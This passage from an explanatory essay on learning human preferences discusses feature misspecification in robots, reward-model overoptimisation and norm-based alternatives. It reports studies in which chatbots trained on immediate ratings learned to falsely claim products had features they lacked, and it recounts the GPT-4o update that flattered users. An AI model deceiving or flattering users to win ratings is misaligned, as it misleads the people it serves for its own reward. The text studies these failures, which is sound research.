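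This is still far from learning preferences over complete futures. The experimenters gave each participant a house plan, displayed as a transparent blueprint, so everyone had a complete and fixed objective from the start. Participants didn't have to trade one feature against another or change their minds after living with the result. The horizon was also short. A training session lasted at most 1,500 steps, and at the discount factor of 0.95 per step, a block placed 100 steps from now counts for about 0.6 per cent as much as one placed immediately. The experiment does establish that a machine can handle a huge number of possible goals if they share a structure it can learn.

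### When the list of features is wrong

A machine that learns preferences usually describes each option by a list of features and tries to estimate how much the person cares about each feature. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated what happens when the list is wrong. A person who sometimes makes mistakes gives a simulated robot a series of orders. The robot uses them to estimate what she wants, then does whatever that estimate rates best, even if that means disobeying her.

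With the right list of features, this robot eventually outperformed one that always obeyed, because it could correct the person's mistakes. When the list was missing features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than the obedient one. When the list contained irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more often than necessary but still did as well as possible after enough orders.

For example, suppose Robbie describes hotels only by their size and how central they are, and scores them by adding up weighted values for the two. One hotel is small and remote, another is large and central, and a third is exactly halfway between them on both. Harriet orders Robbie to book the third because it has a piano. No weights can make it the best of the three, because the large hotel scores highest if Harriet likes size and centrality on balance, and the small one does if she dislikes them. So Robbie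 never books the hotel she asked for, and he treats her order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard for a robot that picks the feature weights under which the person's orders are most likely. Such a robot should nearly always follow the first order it receives, since it has no other evidence. They therefore have it obey the first ten orders and check how often it would have followed each one if that had been the only order it had received. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this safeguard improved the performance of a robot with missing features and did not harm that of a robot with a full list.

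These results support Russell's advice to rule out as little as possible, but they come from simulations with about ten features and many orders. A robot in someone's kitchen may see only a handful of corrections. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) states that a robot must restrict itself to a small set of hypotheses to learn from so little evidence. It proposes letting users edit the robot's list of features in ordinary language, which suits users who know what the robot has overlooked and can name it.

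The robot may also be able to detect the gap by itself. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features included the cup's distance from the laptop and the table, but not from the person. The robot estimated both what people cared about and how well any of its hypotheses explained their movements.

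When participants tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right explanation. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every explanation, as it should. But when the participants stood in a different place, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that they were trying to keep the coffee away from the laptop.

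This is a serious limitation, because features that people care about often occur together. A longer list makes the problem worse in one respect, since the robot is more likely to find a wrong hypothesis that fits the evidence. Bobu and colleagues think the remedy is more varied evidence, which will eventually include something no wrong hypothesis can explain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that the robot get evidence in a different way, by asking people for targeted explanations to correct what it has wrongly learned about their aims.

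*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) aims to keep a robot responsive even if its model of the person is wrong. The robot assumes that people act partly to show it what they want. According to the paper, this reduces the robot's overconfidence and makes it react more to what people do than a robot that takes their behaviour at face value.

None of these methods distinguishes a missing feature from a missing preference. If Harriet has no ranking between law and music and picks at random, a robot like Bobu's should have low confidence in all its hypotheses. It would have the same low confidence if she were choosing consistently for a reason its hypotheses left out. The robot should look for a missing reason only in the second case, because the first has none.

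Even researchers who deliberately give a learner false assumptions tend to leave out the possibility that a person has no utility function. *MAVRL* (2026), which combines several kinds of feedback, describes tests with four errors. In one, the simulated person chooses between options almost at random, but the learner assumes she chooses almost perfectly. If one option is worth a single point more to her than another, she picks it just over 50 per cent of the time, while the learner expects 99 per cent. The other three errors concern mistakes in demonstrations, noise in ratings, and how readily the person stops the machine. In all four, the person has a utility function, and the learner is wrong only about how her behaviour reflects it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises assistance games for a similar omission, since they allow for doubt about which utility function a person has but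 not about whether she has one.

### What a rating covers

Chatbot developers usually rely on a cruder kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to score replies so that the scores predict the raters' choices. It usually uses the formula that Robbie applied to Harriet's choices between law and music, so a reply that scores one point higher should be chosen about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies with high scores. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, the conversations that raters compare differ only in the last message. A rating therefore covers one reply. The rater may consider what will happen if the user follows the advice, but she has to guess, and nothing that happens afterwards changes her rating.

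A reward model can predict ratings well and still be a poor training target. Suppose it scores 100 equally good replies, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The errors average to zero, but the highest-scoring reply will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. Training makes the chatbot favour overrated replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as another case of misspecification, and describes how chatbots learn to be repetitive or long-winded when the reward model overrates these qualities. One remedy is to penalise replies whose scores are less trustworthy.

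### Rating advice after the consequences

Better reward models would not help if the raters judged too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or none. Only the chatbot can see what the products offer.

The customer scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the required feature. Otherwise, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs £800 and she buys one for £1,000, she scores 0.8.

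Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and others on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A larger language model played both customer and rater during training. The chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and satisfaction rose during training while the customers' scores fell below zero. With later ratings, both satisfaction and scores improved.

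They then recruited 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half one trained on later ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

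People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at the end of the conversation, although one gave much worse advice. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

Liang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to improve a rating. A chatbot can help the customer find a better television, or it can make her expect more of the one she chooses. Both raise her rating before she opens the box, but false expectations don't help once she has opened it. Their method can use a model to simulate the consequences, so developers don't have to wait for real ones. This can even be the chatbot's own model of the world, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the simulation wrong.

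The experiment delays the evaluation from the end of the conversation until the customer finds out what she has bought. This reversed the verdict on the two chatbots, but the task was unusually easy to judge. The experimenters told participants which feature they needed, and a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. In the study with real people, participants who bought nothing couldn't tell whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase, because they learned nothing further. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with a long chain of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

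We also can't extend the method indefinitely by asking for ratings later and later. Unlike buying a television, spending twenty years in an orchestra may change what Harriet wants from the choice she is rating. If a chatbot advises her to take up music, that advice will have helped shape the person who rates it in 2045. Carroll and colleagues found that judging everything by a person's final preferences gives a machine an incentive to change them. Nobody who wanted orchids on Harriet's meadow in 2022 will be alive to rate them in 2150. A simulation could describe the meadow to her now, but if it had to describe a complete future, she would face the same problem as with the two films.

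### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The trouble with immediate feedback soon appeared in a deployed chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users posted conversations in which the updated model praised foolish plans and endorsed harmful decisions. Within days, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

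OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later it explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that users' ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

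The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model was specifically for flattery.

This is the company's own account, and the company called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. Even so, the case is awkward for anyone who infers preferences directly from choices. People who clicked thumbs-up presumably did prefer the reply they had just read to a more critical one, but nobody could tell from a single click whether they preferred to spend a year with an assistant that always agreed with them.

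Showing people the consequences before they rate an answer would solve only part of this problem. If a chatbot praises Harriet's plan to sell ice cream in January, she will eventually discover that the advice was bad, but if it praises poems she writes only for herself, she may never discover anything that would lower her rating. On a general test of flattery, where lower scores are better, Liang and colleagues found that training with later ratings reduced the score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, while training with immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

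### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers also write down how they want their assistants to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The edition in force when OpenAI released the flattering update already included an instruction not to flatter users. So a written instruction doesn't determine what a model will do if the training rewards something else.

Under the October 2025 edition, the assistant should support people's relationships with others and not encourage emotional dependence on itself. It may pursue only aims that follow from its instructions and from the document itself, so it may not, for instance, adopt increasing OpenAI's revenue as a goal of its own. This is very different from Russell's machine, whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. OpenAI's assistant is meant to do what people ask within certain limits, and to have no further plan for their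 lives.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers what users want in more detail. It distinguishes a user's immediate request from the goal behind it and from the unstated standards for a good answer. If Harriet asks for help with one paragraph of a letter, she probably doesn't want the rest rewritten, but she does want the letter to persuade its reader. The assistant should also respect her right to make her own decisions and give weight to her long-term wellbeing.

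Under the constitution, relying on an assistant is acceptable if the person would approve of that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and the assistant can write it for her. If she has said that she wants to improve her skills, the assistant should help her learn. The assistant can also give emotional support to someone who turns to it, but it should care whether she has people in her life who can support her too.

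This responds directly to the problem of short-term feedback, since people often endorse their impulses when they act on them and regret them later. It also raises the question of idealisation again. What Harriet would approve of on reflection is easy to determine when she has already said that she wants to learn programming, but harder when reflection could lead her to different conclusions, as with the two improved versions of Harriet who disagreed about Confluence. Anthropic doesn't claim to have solved this. It asks the assistant to draw on what people generally know about being a good influence in someone's life, such as that flattery and isolation are usually harmful, and warns it against being paternalistic.

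In both documents, the user's long-term interests concern her life over the coming years. Neither company asks its assistant to work out how she ranks complete futures.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar choice in 2015, when he distinguished two meanings of value learning. In ambitious value learning, the machine learns a person's preferences about outcomes in the very long run. It could continue to pursue her goals if she died tomorrow, and it might serve them better by following a plan she would never have thought of. In narrow value learning, the machine learns the smaller goals she is already pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps her achieve them.

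Suppose Harriet wants to protect her meadow. A narrow machine would find a suitable charity, explain the legal options and draft the documents. An ambitious machine would try to work out why she cares about orchids and how much she cares about everything else, and might sell the meadow and spend the money on a forest. She would get more of what she wanted if the machine had inferred her preferences correctly, but otherwise she would lose the meadow for something she valued less.

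Rohin Shah, who included Christiano's essay in a 2018 series on value learning, explains why the ambitious version is difficult. The machine has to judge new situations by the standards people use for familiar ones, but people haven't yet developed any standards for sufficiently new situations. Harriet had this problem with Confluence. Narrow value learning avoids the problem by aiming for good behaviour within a limited area, without expecting what the machine has learned to apply far outside it. The assistant in Minecraft and a chatbot that recommends televisions are both narrow learners in this sense.

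Narrow learning may be too weak to keep powerful machines safe, but Christiano thought it might be enough, because people already try to stay informed, keep control of their resources and avoid being harmed by their own machines. A machine that helped Harriet do these things would leave her able to decide about the distant future as she went along. She wouldn't need to rank complete futures now, and the machine wouldn't need to guess her ranking.

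This proposal is attractive because it relies on preferences people clearly have. Harriet may be unable to compare Towns with Confluence, but she knows she wants to understand what her machine is doing. But narrow tasks don't stay narrow as machines become more capable. If Harriet asks for help with running a charity over the next fifty years, the machine will face choices she didn't anticipate and may not be there to make. A series of small tasks can also add up to a large change that nobody chose, as when Harriet approved each step on the way to Confluence. A narrow learner could help her see where the steps were leading, but only if that were part of its task.

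Narrow learning also doesn't remove the need to infer what someone wants. The robot arm had one small task and still confused a wish to protect the laptop with a wish to avoid being scalded. With a small task, though, the person can usually see the mistake and correct it.

### Norms for an assistant's role

Other critics want to replace preferences as the main target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. A good solicitor, for example, has to be honest, keep confidences, explain the options and act on instructions. She can do this without knowing how her client ranks all possible futures. The client's preferences still matter because they determine what he asks her to do, but they don't define what a good solicitor is.

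Standards of this kind avoid several of the difficulties with complete preferences. They don't require Harriet to rank law and music, since a good careers adviser can help her think about both without steering her towards either. They also give some guidance when her preferences may change, because an adviser who deceives people does wrong even if they are glad of it later. That would rule out converting Bob to conspiracy theories, whatever scores he might give afterwards. They can also protect other people, whose interests don't appear in the user's ratings.

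In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how far research on value alignment depends on preferences. They took four widely cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers that cited them, and annotated 94 that focused on values. Most of the 94 did not define values and used preferences as a substitute. Smart and colleagues object that this can reduce complicated ideas, which differ between cultures, to choices between two options.

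Their sample exaggerates how dominant preferences are in the field as a whole. The four papers they started from all belong to work on human feedback, and papers that cite such work are especially likely to use preferences. But widely used chatbots are also built with this approach, so the finding matters for those systems. The authors scored the papers themselves, so their own views could have influenced the result.

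In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines represent values in a richer form than a utility function, a ranking or a loose piece of text. The representation should separate a person's lasting values from her passing wishes, include the social setting of her choices, and help the machine apply a value in a new area. They would use the same approach for institutions such as markets and regulators, because a machine that serves its owner faithfully can still do harm if the owner's aims conflict with everyone else's. Such a system should treat the thumbs-up that rewarded flattery as a passing wish.

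But norms and rich descriptions of values also face cases that nobody foresaw, just as preferences do. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but its words don't settle whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. Someone has to judge, perhaps by asking what the rule is for, and people who agree on the rule may disagree about its purpose.

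Confluence would raise many such questions. Suppose Harriet's assistant must keep her secrets, and two of her friends merge with a mind to which she has told one secret. Does the assistant break a confidence if it then speaks freely to that mind? Suppose it must get a person's consent before acting on her behalf. If the person who gave instructions on Monday has become part of someone else by Thursday, whose consent does it need? Our norms assume that people are separate and last for years. If that assumption fails, the assistant has to extend the norms, and reasonable people could disagree about how. The same problem arose when Armstrong's procedure was used to extend Harriet's partial preferences to unfamiliar worlds.

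Developers have met this problem in a milder form. Anthropic's constitution mostly favours judgement over strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. It keeps a small number of absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic. Judgement gives the machine a way to act in new situations, but the machine has to acquire standards for that judgement from somewhere. If they come from raters who compare pairs of replies, the machine again depends on preferences with a very short horizon.

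The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that norms remove the need to decide what matters in strange cases, but it is weaker against the claim that norms make such cases easier to handle. A society that relies on norms can use courts and public debate to decide about bicycles when the first cyclist arrives at the park. A machine that maximises a utility function over complete futures needs an answer for every case, including those nobody has thought of, before it can compare its plans. A machine in a limited role can stop at an unforeseen case and refer it to the people affected. But sometimes it will have no time to ask, or doing nothing will cause harm, and then it has to make the judgement alone.
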